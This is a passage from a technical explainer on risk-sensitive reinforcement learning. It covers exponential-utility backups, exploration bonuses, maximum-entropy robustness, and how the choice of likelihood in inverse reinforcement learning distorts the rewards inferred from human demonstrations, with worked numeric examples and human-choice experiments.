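### An actor-critic with an adjustable attitude

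*Risk-Sensitive Variational Actor-Critic* (Granados, Ebrahimi and Pacheco, 2025) presents an algorithm that learns the tilted dynamics explicitly. The algorithm fits one network to the real transitions and rewards, then trains a second network to produce more favourable ones, subject to a KL penalty. It trains the policy on the second network's predictions. If the temperature is negative, the second network learns to produce less favourable transitions and rewards instead.

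They introduce the idea with three actions. The first always gives a reward of 1, the second gives 0 or 4 with equal probability, and the third gives 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. A risk-neutral agent chooses the second, which has the highest average reward. An agent with exponential utility chooses the third when its temperature is between 0 and about 5.3, and the first when its temperature is between about −1.6 and 0.

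Granados and colleagues ran three trained policies for 1,000 episodes each in a grid with a cliff. The risk-seeking policy, at a temperature of 1, took the shortest path and sometimes fell. The risk-averse policy, at −0.5, made a long detour, and ordinary Q-learning took a route in between. In another comparison with five runs, the algorithm adjusted a positive temperature automatically, and its average return on this task was about the same as that of Q-learning.

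Another test used a square with sides at x = −7 and x = 7. The agent started in the middle and lost 0.1 per step, and random noise disturbed its moves. Leaving through the bottom earned a reward of up to 100, in proportion to the distance from the centre line, while leaving through a side brought a penalty of 100. At a temperature of 2, most episodes ended between 5.6 and 7 from the centre line. At −2, most ended within 2.8 of it, and at 100, most ended between 2.8 and 5.6 from it.

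The largest experiments used simulated robots and added a random reward, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10, in part of their environment. The time a robot spends there therefore measures its attitude to risk. A risk-seeking agent values the noise as much as an extra reward of 50 per step at a temperature of 1, and 0.5 per step at a temperature of 100. The main comparison used risk-averse agents, with ten runs per method. Granados and colleagues report that their algorithm avoided the noisy region and obtained higher returns than three other risk-averse methods. Risk-seeking agents appear only in a supplementary comparison of temperatures, with five runs each.

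Together, these experiments show that changing the temperature changes behaviour in the expected direction. They don't show that risk-seeking improves the average return.

In the theory, the value estimate is trained on the reward minus the KL penalties, but Granados and colleagues left out the penalties in the continuous experiments because including them made training unstable. Without them, the value of a gamble is its average under the tilted odds rather than its certainty equivalent. For the gamble on 10 or −1 at α = 1, this raises the value from 7.70 to almost 10. They found that the omission didn't affect control of the risk attitude.

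### Harder prompts in language-model training

Exponential utility could also counteract narrow exploration in language models, where training mainly reinforces answers that the model already gives often. Suppose a model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, for a reward of 1, and otherwise receives 0. The certainty equivalent for this prompt is

α log(1 + p(exp(1/α) − 1))

Its slope shows how much a small increase in p is worth. Under the average reward, the slope is 1 for every prompt. At α = 0.2, it is 11.9 for a prompt that the model solves 1% of the time and 0.22 for one that it solves 90% of the time. Training on the sum of these values therefore gives a small improvement on the hard prompt 54 times as much weight as an equal improvement on the easy one.

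The best policy for each prompt stays the same, since the certainty equivalent rises with p. But training weights the prompts differently, and does less to improve reliability on prompts the model already answers correctly most of the time. The logarithm must apply to each prompt separately. If the program averages the exponentials over prompts before taking the logarithm, rewards of 0 and 1 again give every prompt the same weight.

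As with reweighting whole conversations, the exponential also favours lucky replies if a user or an unreliable tool affects the result.

### Uncertainty that learning removes

The argument for exploration is strongest when the agent is unsure how its environment works. Suppose it can choose between a certain reward of 1 and either of two levers. The first lever gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise, independently on each pull, and the agent knows this. The second lever gives the same reward on every pull, and the agent knows only that this reward is 10 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise.

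For a single try, the two levers are the same gamble, and exponential utility at α = 1 values both at 7.70. Over 100 tries, pulling the first lever every time gives an average total of 10, and taking the sure payment every time gives 100. An agent that tries the second lever once and then keeps whichever option is better averages 188. Trying the second lever once is worthwhile for any agent with at least three tries, including a risk-neutral one.

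An objective can favour this sort of experiment without favouring noise. For each possible model θ of the environment, first average the return over environment noise to get J(π,θ). Then apply the exponential only to the agent's uncertainty about θ:

α log E_θ[exp(J(π,θ)/α)] ≈ E_θ[J(π,θ)] + Var_θ(J(π,θ))/(2α)

The first lever's average payoff is known, so it gets no bonus. The second lever gets one until the agent has tried it.

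Brendan O'Donoghue's K-learning applies this principle to reinforcement learning. It keeps optimistic values based on the agent's uncertainty about average future reward, and chooses actions by softmax at the same temperature. For a single repeated choice with Gaussian rewards of known variance σ² and a very uncertain starting belief, the bonus after n tries is σ²/(2αn). With a standard deviation of 3 and α = 1, it falls from 4.5 after one try to 0.045 after a hundred. If the exponential were applied to individual rewards instead, the bonus would stay at 4.5. O'Donoghue also proved that K-learning's expected loss from exploration grows roughly as the square root of the number of steps, so the loss per step shrinks.

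Removing all risk-seeking can also remove useful exploration. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) uses K-learning to criticize the risk-neutral form of control as inference, which plans with the agent's average model and so assigns no value to finding out which model is right. Suppose the agent can choose the second lever or any of 100 safe actions worth 1 each. The lever's average value is 0.1, so at α = 1 a softmax agent with the expectation backup tries it 0.4% of the time and needs about 250 steps on average to learn its reward. Applying the exponential to the uncertain reward raises the probability of trying the lever to 89%.

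In *Tractable Optimism*, Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues try to combine this kind of exploration with the linear Bellman equation. They start from a strategy that chooses the best policy under the most favourable model consistent with the data. Searching over policies and models together is usually too difficult, so they replace the limits on both with KL penalties of equal weight. In each episode, these penalties measure divergence from the previous policy and the current model estimate.

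Their variance formula, like the one above, covers only uncertainty about the model. But the version with the linear equation penalizes each next-state distribution for departing from the current estimate. If that estimate includes environment noise, the agent can assume better luck as easily as a better model. At a fixed temperature, it would remain risk-seeking even with a perfect estimate, so the programmer would have to raise the temperature as data accumulate. Bhole and colleagues list how to schedule these increases as an open question. They also don't know whether, with the added penalties, total loss would still grow no faster than the square root of the number of episodes, as the original strategy guarantees.

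An exploration bonus is justified only if the agent will observe the result and can act on it later. So if training never reveals which of several conflicting reward models is right, it is still better to average their scores before exponentiating.

### Why random actions can be robust

Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine proved in 2022 that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning solves some robust control problems, in which an opponent may change the environment after the agent has chosen its policy. The log-sum-exp identity shows where this protection comes from, even though the expectation backup is neutral towards risk.

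Suppose the opponent lowers the reward of each action a by δ(a), where a negative δ(a) raises it. For any policy π, the identity gives

α log Σ exp(δ(a)/α) ≥ E_π[δ] + αH(π)

If the opponent must keep the left side at or below a budget ε, then

E_π[r − δ] ≥ E_π[r] + αH(π) − ε

The right side is the maximum-entropy objective minus a constant, so maximizing that objective also maximizes a guarantee that holds under every permitted change in the rewards.

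For example, suppose two actions are worth 1 each, with α = 1 and ε = 1. If the agent always chooses the same action, the opponent can bring the agent's reward arbitrarily close to 0 by raising the reward of the unused action. If the agent chooses each action half the time, its average reward can't fall below 0.69. The opponent doesn't know which action the agent will draw, so it has to spread its budget over both.

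This protection comes from randomness in the actions and covers changes that the agent didn't plan for. The same agent is still indifferent to known environment noise in the equal-mean test. Eysenbach and Levine also have a result for changes in the transitions, but it gives only a lower bound and requires a modified reward.

A risk-averse agent instead guards against less favourable transitions, since it plans as if an opponent chose them. The conditioned policy's action penalty guards against changed rewards in the same way as the maximum-entropy objective, but its guarantee applies under dynamics tilted towards favourable outcomes. The real transitions are usually less favourable when the environment is noisy, so the agent may receive less than the guaranteed amount even if nobody changes the rewards.

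## Choosing a likelihood for human demonstrations

The calculations so far derived an agent's actions from known rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers rewards from a person's observed actions. It needs a likelihood, a formula that gives the probability of each action for any candidate reward, and it searches for the reward that makes the observed actions most probable. A likelihood with the exponential backup assumes that the person counts on good luck. Such a person would gamble for a modest prize, so the method underestimates prizes that come with a risk.

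How much this matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and Abate (2022) explain in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an engineer who wants a robot to copy an expert can use any reward that produces similar behaviour, but someone who wants to learn a person's preferences needs that person's actual reward. An error that is harmless in the first case can be serious in the second.

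### Three likelihoods

Three likelihoods are in common use, often called "Boltzmann-rational" or "maximum-entropy". In all three, the person chooses by softmax, with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/α), but the likelihoods differ in how they compute Q.

| Likelihood | Q(s,a) | V(s) |
|---|---|---|
| softmax over optimal Q-values | r(s,a) + E[V(s')] | max of Q(s,a) over actions |
| causal-entropy policy | r(s,a) + E[V(s')] | α log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α) |
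| weighted trajectories | r(s,a) + α log E[exp(V(s')/α)] | α log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α) |

The first describes someone who values each action as if all later choices will be perfect, yet chooses noisily at every step. Skalse and Abate reserve the name "Boltzmann-rational" for this model. (Their parameter β corresponds to 1/α here, although they call it a temperature.) The second is the policy from Ziebart's principle of maximum causal entropy. The third starts from a formula for whole trajectories,

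p(τ) ∝ p(s₁) · Π p(s'|s,a) · exp(R/α)

and adds up the probabilities of all trajectories that begin with a given action. The result is the conditioned policy with equal weight on every action. Only this third likelihood uses the exponential backup, although researchers call both the second and the third "maximum entropy".

The second and third likelihoods are the same when transitions are deterministic. Gleave and Toyer prove that the causal-entropy policy then gives each feasible trajectory from a fixed start a probability proportional to exp(R). The first and second likelihoods are the same when no choices remain after the current one, even if transitions are random, because V(s') is then the reward still to come.

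The first two can differ even without noise. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with three equally good routes from A to B. One route leaves A on its own road, while the other two share a road and separate later. Softmax over optimal Q-values divides the probability evenly at each junction, so the first route gets 50% and the others get 25% each. Weighting trajectories gives each route one third, and so does the causal-entropy policy. Ziebart and colleagues consider the uneven split a fault of the first model because it depends on where the roads branch and changes for the return trip.

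It is less clear whether people behave more like the second model. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) offers an argument in its favour. A traveller who expects to make mistakes may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with several changes, because there is less to get wrong. The causal-entropy policy accounts for its own future randomness in this way, whereas the first model assumes that the traveller plans as if they will never miss a connection.

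### The backward pass of 2008

Ziebart and colleagues first derived the trajectory formula for deterministic environments, with α = 1. To extend it to random environments, they supposed that the outcomes of every possible action are fixed in advance. Given a list o of these outcomes, the environment is deterministic, so the original formula applies, with a normalizing constant Z(o) specific to that list. The full model averages over all lists, weighting each by its true probability.

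This average is usually impractical to compute. Ziebart and colleagues therefore assumed that random transitions have a limited effect on behaviour and that Z(o) is the same for every list. With a constant Z(o), the average reduces to the trajectory formula above.

The assumption fails badly for gambles with large prizes. In the familiar choice between a sure 1 and a gamble with a 10% chance of 10 and a 90% chance of −1, Z(o) = e¹⁰ + e ≈ 22,029 if the already determined outcome is a win, and Z(o) = e⁻¹ + e ≈ 3.09 if it is a loss. Treating these values as equal gives the winning list about 7,000 times too much weight relative to the losing one.

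The full average isn't a good model of ordinary gambling either, because it describes a person who knows the outcome before choosing. Such a person gambles 21% of the time, the same rate as with shared noise in Tolpin's method. The rate is 99.9% under the approximation and 29% under the expectation backup.

The algorithm that computes the model has five steps:

1. Set Z(s) = 1 for every state at the end of the horizon.
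2. Working backwards, compute Z(s,a) = exp(r(s)) · Σ p(s'|s,a) Z(s') for each action, and then Z(s) = Σ Z(s,a) over the actions.
3. Set the policy to π(a|s) = Z(s,a)/Z(s).
4. Working forwards from the first state, compute how often this policy visits each state: D(s') at the next step is Σ D(s) π(a|s) p(s'|s,a), summed over states and actions. (The published formula has the two states the wrong way round.)
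5. Compare the features of the visited states with those in the demonstrations, adjust the reward weights and repeat.

Transition probabilities have different effects in steps 2 and 4. In step 2 they weight an average of Z, the exponential of a value, so this step is the exponential backup before taking the logarithm. In step 4 they act as ordinary transition probabilities, describing how the real environment responds to the policy.

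As a result, the trajectory formula and step 4 give different average features when transitions are random. The formula implies tilted dynamics, under which a gamble wins more often than it really does. The algorithm therefore doesn't maximize the likelihood of the demonstrated trajectories, although Ziebart and colleagues intended it to. The two averages agree when transitions are deterministic.

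Their own application was of this kind. They recorded 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh for twelve weeks, over more than 100,000 miles, and modelled the road network, which had over 300,000 segments, as deterministic. After learning from a fifth of the usable trips, they predicted the routes of 7,403 others. The most probable route under their model shared 78.8% of its distance with the route actually driven, compared with 77.3% for softmax over optimal Q-values and 72.4% for a model that picks the fastest route. This is modest evidence for weighting whole routes. It doesn't help decide how to treat noise, because the second and third likelihoods are identical in a deterministic network.

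### What the causal-entropy version changed

In 2009, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, reported extending their approach to random dynamics. The causal-entropy version, which Ziebart set out in full in his 2010 thesis, changes step 2 to

log Z(s,a) = r(s) + Σ p(s'|s,a) log Z(s')

which is the expectation backup. The other steps can stay as they are.

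The change also makes step 4 correct. Under the causal-entropy model, the probability of a demonstrated trajectory is a product of action probabilities and true transition probabilities. The transition probabilities don't depend on the reward weights, so they don't affect which weights fit best. Gleave and Toyer show that the gradient of the log-likelihood is then the demonstrators' average features minus the policy's average features under the true dynamics, which is what steps 4 and 5 compute. But in the trajectory formula, a single normalizing constant covers both actions and transitions, so the program adjusts the rewards to account for lucky transitions.

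The earlier form is still taught and used. Oh's lecture course *Robot Learning* teaches the 2008 paper, which gives the formula for random transitions and states the assumption of limited randomness in a single sentence. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) provides an exact algorithm for the original model, applies it to a large set of driving data and encourages further work on it. An exact algorithm removes approximation errors, but in a random environment it still computes an exponential average over next states.

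Some neural network methods also build on the 2008 formula. Guided cost learning, for instance, samples trajectories from a convenient policy and estimates the average features by weighting each trajectory by exp(R) divided by its probability under that policy. Gleave and Toyer point out that the method's derivation is sound only for deterministic dynamics. If a programmer uses it in a random environment and divides by the action probabilities alone, the lucky transitions keep their extra weight and the estimate converges to the average under tilted dynamics.

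### Inferring a prize

Suppose a person is indifferent between a sure payment of 1 and a gamble that pays G with probability 0.1 and loses 1 otherwise. The observer knows the odds, the loss and the sure payment, but not G, the value of the prize to the person. Both actions have the same Q, so the person picks each half the time.

Under the expectation backup, 0.1·G − 0.9 = 1, which gives G = 19. The first two likelihoods agree on this because no choices follow the gamble. Under the exponential backup at α = 1,

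0.1·exp(G) + 0.9·exp(−1) = exp(1)

so exp(G) = 23.87 and G ≈ 3.17. Both likelihoods reproduce the observed behaviour exactly, but one puts the prize at six times the other's figure.

If the person is in fact risk-neutral, the prize is worth 19. A risk-neutral assistant that acts on the person's behalf but uses the lower figure of 3.17 values the gamble at 0.317 − 0.9 ≈ −0.58. It will avoid a gamble that the person considers as good as a sure 1, and would even accept a sure loss of up to about 0.58 to do so.

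The size of the error depends on the temperature. Here the observer can't set the temperature freely, because it describes how consistently the person chooses. The second column of this table shows how often the person would pick a sure 1 over a sure 0.

| α | Picks a sure 1 over a sure 0 | Inferred prize, exponential backup | Risk-neutral value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 1.23 | −0.78 |
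| 1 | 73% | 3.17 | −0.58 |
| 10 | 52% | 10.7 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 50.2% | 17.4 | 0.84 |

The expectation backup gives 19 in every row. The exponential likelihood therefore produces the largest errors for careful, consistent demonstrators, whose data should be the most informative. Many programs fix α at 1 and let the reward weights set the scale. This hides the effect but doesn't remove it, because a consistent demonstrator then gets large weights, which have the same effect as a low temperature.

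If the assistant also plans with the exponential backup, the errors cancel for this one gamble, because the assistant will be indifferent just as the person is. They no longer cancel when the odds change. Suppose the same prize now comes with probability 0.5, and the alternative is a guaranteed 5. A risk-neutral person for whom the prize is worth 19 values the new gamble at 9 and takes it 98% of the time at α = 1. With G = 3.17, the exponential backup gives the gamble a value of 2.49 and predicts that the person will take it only 8% of the time.

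### Fitting actions or whole trajectories

The figure of 3.17 comes from fitting the person's choices. A program can also fit the trajectory formula to whole trajectories, including what happened after each choice, and the result is then even further from 19. In a typical set of 100 demonstrations, the person takes the sure payment 50 times, wins 5 times and loses 45 times. The best fit makes the modelled probability of a win equal to its observed frequency:

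0.1·exp(G) / (0.1·exp(G) + 0.9·exp(−1) + exp(1)) = 0.05

This gives G ≈ 0.47, less than the sure payment. The formula predicts that a valuable prize will turn up more often than the true odds allow. Since the prize turned up in only a tenth of the gambles, the program estimates that the person placed a low value on it.

If the loss and the sure payment are also unknown, the trajectory formula can fit these data perfectly, but only by making all three rewards equal. The fitted rewards then wrongly imply that people are indifferent between winning and losing, because the formula doesn't account for people's inability to change the odds.

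Step 4 of the 2008 algorithm avoids this error because it computes the average features under the true dynamics. The modelled frequency of a win is then 0.1 times the probability of gambling, which matches the data when the person gambles half the time. The algorithm therefore gives 3.17.

Luck in the data can also affect the causal-entropy model if the program matches features. Suppose 8 of the 50 gambles happen to win. To reproduce 8 wins in 100 trials at the true odds, the policy would have to gamble 80% of the time, which requires 0.1·G − 1.9 = log 4 and hence G ≈ 32.9. Fitting the actions alone still gives G = 19, because the person gambled 50 times regardless of the outcomes. Gleave and Toyer's equivalence between matching features and maximizing likelihood assumes that the demonstrated transitions follow the true probabilities, which is only approximately true in a small data set.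 Ziebart and colleagues noted in 2008 that removing this source of variance makes better use of limited data.

### What a wrong behavioural model can do

Skalse and Abate study such errors in general. They treat a behavioural model as a function from rewards to policies. The person follows a function g, but the program models the person with a function f. With unlimited data, the program finds a reward for which f gives the person's policy. The model f is robust to g if the inferred reward is always close enough to the true one. Their analysis covers the first two likelihoods and the assumption of perfect optimality. Because g can be any function, the results also apply when the person follows the third likelihood and the program uses one of the first two.

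Two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when a combination of three changes can turn one into the other. The first change multiplies all rewards by a positive constant. The second, potential shaping, adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to each reward for some function Φ of the state, which changes every policy's return from a given start state by the same amount. The third, called S'-redistribution, moves reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping the average the same.

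The first two likelihoods give the same policy after any potential shaping or S'-redistribution, and after no other change to the reward. In the gambling example, they give the same policy for a prize of 19 and a loss of −1, a prize of 10 and a loss of 0, or a certain 1, because all three average 1. This does no harm to a risk-neutral assistant in the same environment, because its choices depend only on the average. The exponential backup at α = 1 values the three options at 16.7, 7.7 and 1, so a person who follows it prefers more spread. A program that assumes the person uses an ordinary average will misinterpret this preference as a higher average reward.

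If a program only needs to find out which policies are optimal, it can assume softmax over optimal Q-values even when the person doesn't exactly follow that model. Skalse and Abate prove that the program succeeds if the person takes every action with some probability and takes the optimal actions most often, whatever the exact frequencies. It can fail if the person breaks either condition. A person who follows the exponential backup breaks the second condition by choosing the gamble on 10 or −1 over a sure 1.

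For a person who follows the causal-entropy policy, the entropy bonus makes a state with eight equivalent actions more attractive than a state with one. At α = 1, a program that assumes softmax over optimal Q-values wrongly infers an extra reward of log 8 ≈ 2.08 from this preference, even in a deterministic environment.

A program needs a much more accurate model to recover the ranking of all policies. If it assumes either of the first two likelihoods, it is guaranteed to recover the ranking only if the model is correct in everything except possibly the temperature. The guarantee therefore fails if the person follows the other of the two, or follows the third in an environment where it differs from the assumed one.

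A wrong temperature is harmless only if the reward scale is free, so that the error just rescales the inferred reward. Suppose the person gambles 73% of the time and the true temperature is 1. With the sure payment fixed at 1 and the loss at −1, the expectation backup gives G = 29. If the program assumes α = 2, it gives G = 39, which is not a rescaling because the sure payment and the loss stay the same.

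In 2022, Skalse and Abate supposed that nearly correct transition probabilities would lead to a nearly correct ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, test this idea using a distance between rewards that runs from 0 to 1 and is zero when the rewards rank policies identically. They prove that for any model unaffected by S'-redistribution, even the smallest error in the transition probabilities makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards. They prove a similar result for errors in the discount factor.

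A gamble shows how a tiny error can have such an effect. If the program assumes a 10% chance of winning 9,000 and a 90% chance of losing 1,000, the gamble averages zero, so the program can't distinguish it from one with no rewards. If the true chance of winning is 11%, the gamble is worth 100 on average. The data don't prevent the program from choosing such extreme rewards.

These are worst cases over all possible rewards, and Skalse and Abate note that restricting the rewards may help. For example, when the loss is known to be −1, a program that assumes an 11% chance of winning infers a prize of 17.2 instead of 19. A risk-neutral assistant with the correct odds then values the gamble at 0.82 instead of 1. In this example, using slightly wrong odds with the right average causes a much smaller error than using the right odds with an exponential average.

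Skalse and Abate's theorem on transition errors doesn't cover the exponential likelihood directly, since tilted dynamics change with the reward. Another of their theorems, about small errors in the observed policy, applies to any continuous behavioural model. Someone who takes a gamble 50.1% of the time behaves almost identically to someone who takes it 49.9% of the time, but they have opposite preferences. No choice of likelihood protects against this, so an observer who infers preferences from near-indifference needs a lot of data. Skalse and Abate also cite a 2021 experimental study by Chan and colleagues, which found that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors in the inferred reward and that more accurate models reduce them.

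### Checks before choosing

The choice of likelihood depends first on whether the environment's transitions are deterministic or random. If they are deterministic, the only decision is whether to divide probability at each choice or weight whole routes. If they are random, the next thing to check is whether the possible next states differ in value. A delivery robot whose wheels slip by a few millimetres has random transitions that hardly affect its reward, but a driver who takes a mountain pass that may be closed is taking a significant risk.

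The observer should also find out what the demonstrators knew. If the driver heard on the radio that the pass was open, choosing it wasn't a gamble. The observer can check for this by comparing the next states in the demonstrations with the assumed transition probabilities, because informed demonstrators get good outcomes more often than those probabilities predict. If the two disagree, either the probabilities are wrong or the demonstrators had information that should be included in the state.

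For a person who doesn't know the outcome and has no known taste for risk, the causal-entropy policy and softmax over optimal Q-values are both reasonable. The causal-entropy policy suits people who allow for their own later mistakes, while softmax over optimal Q-values avoids rewarding states merely for offering many equivalent actions. In a random environment, the trajectory formula is appropriate only if there is evidence that the person seeks risk and the degree of risk-seeking matches the randomness of the person's choices.

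A likelihood with separate temperatures for actions and environment noise is more flexible, but it needs more varied data. If κ is the temperature in the average over next states, indifference in the single gamble is compatible with κ = 1 and a prize of 3.17, κ = 10 and a prize of 10.7, or an ordinary average and a prize of 19. A second gamble with the same prize and different odds can distinguish these explanations, as the 98% and 8% predictions above show.

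As in planning, the line of code that carries value back from the next states shows which backup a program uses. Programs that reweight sampled trajectories may have no such line, so testing them on artificial data is safer. The programmer can generate data with 50 sure payments, 5 wins and 45 losses, fix the loss at −1, the sure payment at 1 and α at 1, and have the program estimate the prize.

| Inferred prize | What the program does |
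|---|---|
| 19 | takes an ordinary average over next states |
| 3.17 | uses the exponential backup and fits actions, or features under the true dynamics |
| 0.47 | fits whole trajectories weighted by p(s'\|s,a) and exp(R) |
| −1.82 | fits whole trajectories weighted by exp(R) alone |

In the last row, the program also leaves out the transition probabilities. This adds the noise bonus to the tilting, and the program infers a prize that is worse than the loss. The test doesn't distinguish softmax over optimal Q-values from the causal-entropy policy, but the three equal routes do, because the separate route has a probability of one half under softmax and one third under the causal-entropy policy.

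The choice of backup matters little when returns vary little compared with α, because the exponential backup then adds only about Var/(2α) to an action's value. It also matters little when the goal is to imitate a person in the same environment and there is enough data on every choice, since either likelihood can reproduce a single observed frequency. It matters more when the observer wants to infer the reward itself, plans with that reward under different odds, or uses one reward to explain choices among several gambles.

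## Comparing the models with human choices

If people choose according to the exponential backup, those who choose more randomly should be less risk-seeking, because the temperature α determines both how random their choices are and how much they like risk. An experiment can test this prediction. In the expectation backup, the temperature affects only the randomness.

### Choice noise and the risk premium

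If a prize follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3, a person using the exponential backup values it at its mean plus a premium of variance/(2α), or 4.5/α.

| α | Picks a sure 1 over a sure 0 | Premium for the uncertain prize | Picks the prize over its mean for sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 9 | over 99.99% |
| 1 | 73% | 4.5 | 98.9% |
| 3 | 58% | 1.5 | 62% |
| 10 | 52% | 0.45 | 51% |

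The premium times α is 4.5 in every row. Under the expectation backup, the premium is zero and everyone picks the prize half the time.

To test this, an experimenter has to estimate choice noise and risk attitude separately. Write Δ for the prize's mean minus the sure payment. With separate temperatures α for actions and κ for outcomes, the log-odds of picking the prize are

Δ/α + variance/(2ακ)

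An experimenter who varies Δ and the variance independently can fit a coefficient for each. The coefficient of Δ gives α, and the coefficient of the variance then gives κ. The exponential backup requires κ = α, so the variance coefficient must be α²/2. Under the expectation backup, it must be zero. A negative variance coefficient indicates risk aversion.

For example, a person who picks a sure 1 over a sure 0 in 73% of choices has α = 1. If the same person is indifferent between a sure loss of 1 and a gamble with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, the premium is −1 and κ is −4.5. But people rarely make mistakes between two sure amounts and may be more erratic with gambles. Choices between two gambles with the same spread but different means therefore measure noise better, because the premium cancels.

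Counting how often people gamble is not enough to measure how much they like risk. In the earlier choice between a sure 1 and a gamble on 10 or −1, a risk-neutral softmax chooser gambles more often at α = 10 than at α = 1, although its attitude to risk is the same. The payoffs should also be small, because if a person values each extra dollar less than the last, that will affect the variance coefficient.

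### How people choose between gambles

*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik et al., 2020) gives a typical example of human risk aversion. Offered a sure $100 or an 80% chance of $130, people tend to take the sure payment, although the gamble is worth $104 on average. Both backups predict that most choices will favour the gamble, and the exponential backup predicts a larger majority.

People are not always risk-averse, however. In experiments that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, the median valuations were risk-seeking for some of the four gambles and risk-averse for others. The last column shows the exponential certainty equivalent at α = 50, which roughly matches the median valuation of the first gamble.

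| Gamble | Average | Median valuation | Exponential, α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | $5 | $14 | $14 |
| 95% chance of winning $100 | $95 | $78 | $98 |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 | −$2 |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$84 | −$86 |

The exponential formula comes close to people's valuations for the two gambles where they sought risk, an unlikely gain and a likely loss, but fails for the other two. No single temperature can fit all four, because a positive α puts every valuation above the gamble's average and a negative α puts every valuation below it. The same temperature also sets how random choices are, so at α = 50 a person would choose a sure $10 over nothing only 55% of the time.

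Tversky and Kahneman's cumulative prospect theory explains the pattern by transforming both payoffs and probabilities. People respond less to differences between large amounts than between small ones, and losses matter more to them than equal gains. They also give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. With the parameter Tversky and Kahneman estimated for gains, a 5% chance counts as about 13% and a 95% chance as about 79%. Tilted dynamics give extra weight only to good outcomes, whereas people also give too much weight to rare losses.

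Exponential utility is a problematic model even of people who are consistently risk-averse. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) cites Matthew Rabin's theorem that slight caution about moderate stakes implies extreme caution about large ones. For instance, a person with exponential utility who barely refuses a coin toss that wins $11 or loses $10 has an α of about −110. That person must also refuse any coin toss that could lose $77, even if the other side pays a billion dollars.

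### Driving behind an erratic car

Singh and colleagues also tested a more flexible model on ten people in a driving simulator, who had to follow another car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the leading car carried on as before, accelerated or braked, each with probability 0.3, or changed lanes with probability 0.1. The participants practiced for a minute, then drove for one minute to provide training data and another to test the predictions.

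In the model, a driver considers a set of possible probabilities and judges each plan by its highest average cost under any of them. If the set contains only the true probabilities, the driver is risk-neutral. A separate temperature parameter sets how random the choices are, so a careful driver can be consistent without being risk-seeking. The comparison model took an ordinary average over the leading car's manoeuvres, using the true probabilities.

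Singh and colleagues found that drivers ranged from risk-neutral to highly risk-averse. One cautious driver stayed about six car lengths behind on average, and in the fitted model the chance of braking was between about 0.5 and 0.85. A driver who appeared risk-neutral stayed about three car lengths behind. The risk-sensitive model reduced the error in predicting the distance between the cars for all ten people, by 2.6% to 22.0%, with an average of 10.6%.

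This is evidence about real behaviour, and the improvement appeared in data the model had not seen. But it doesn't fully separate attitudes to risk from beliefs about probabilities, because the participants knew the four possible manoeuvres but not how likely each one was. Someone who mistakenly expected frequent braking would drive like someone especially afraid of it. The models also ranged only from risk-neutral to worst-case planning, so the study was poorly suited to finding risk-seekers.

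### Yellow lights and towers of cups

Kwon and colleagues compared prospect theory with a softmax over expected rewards. They asked 30 people online to imagine returning a rental car as a traffic light turned yellow. Stopping meant a late fee, and accelerating meant a $500 ticket if the light turned red. The researchers set the chance of red at 5% or 95%, and varied the time limit and how much they told people about the odds.

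Most people chose to stop in every condition, even when the chance of red was 5% and accelerating had the higher expected reward. They picked the better option in 93% of separate trials where the expected rewards were far apart, so they weren't simply choosing at random. A softmax over expected rewards can't explain why most people stopped in the 5% condition, because it never gives the option with the lower expected reward more than half the probability. The exponential backup would fit even worse, because it values the risky option above its expected reward.

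In a second task, people built a tower of cups with a robot. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable tower earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it earned 21 points on average. Most of the 50 people in an online survey preferred the stable tower. In the laboratory, ten people practised with the robot and then chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. The exponential backup predicts that people will choose the stable tower 47% of the time at α = 100 and 0.1% at α = 10.

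Prospect theory fitted the choices much better than the softmax model in both tasks when people preferred the safer option with the lower average. At a 95% chance of red, where stopping was also the better choice on average, the two models fitted equally well. The better fit is only weak evidence for the theory's exact form, because prospect theory has five more parameters and the researchers measured the fit on the same choices they used to estimate the parameters. The statistical test for the online tower survey has 29 degrees of freedom, which suggests that it compared 30 draws of the fitted parameters rather than 50 people.

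The laboratory results are more direct evidence that the prediction was useful. When the robot's model predicted that people would build the stable tower, the robot got in their way less, and the pairs finished sooner. Kwon and colleagues warn that the extra parameters could lead to overfitting when data are scarce. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, a 2026 survey of traffic models, adds that prospect theory is hard to calibrate from driving data and doesn't describe how choices develop over time.

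### Learning from experience

Experience can also change how people respond to risk. *A Bayesian latent class reinforcement learning framework* (2025) analyses data from a driving simulator at the University of Sydney. Participants chose between a route that always took five minutes and one whose travel time varied. They chose the variable route 66.5% of the time in the simulator and 57% in hypothetical questions. Participants who started in the simulator chose it 69% of the time there.

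The paper interprets this as greater tolerance of risk after experience. But the participants didn't know the distribution of travel times at first, so they may have learned that the unreliable route was better than they had expected. The analysis also excludes some people who always chose the same route, which could remove those with the strongest preferences. To separate learning from risk attitude, an experimenter would need to record participants' estimates of the travel times as well as their choices.

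### Judging outcomes or decisions

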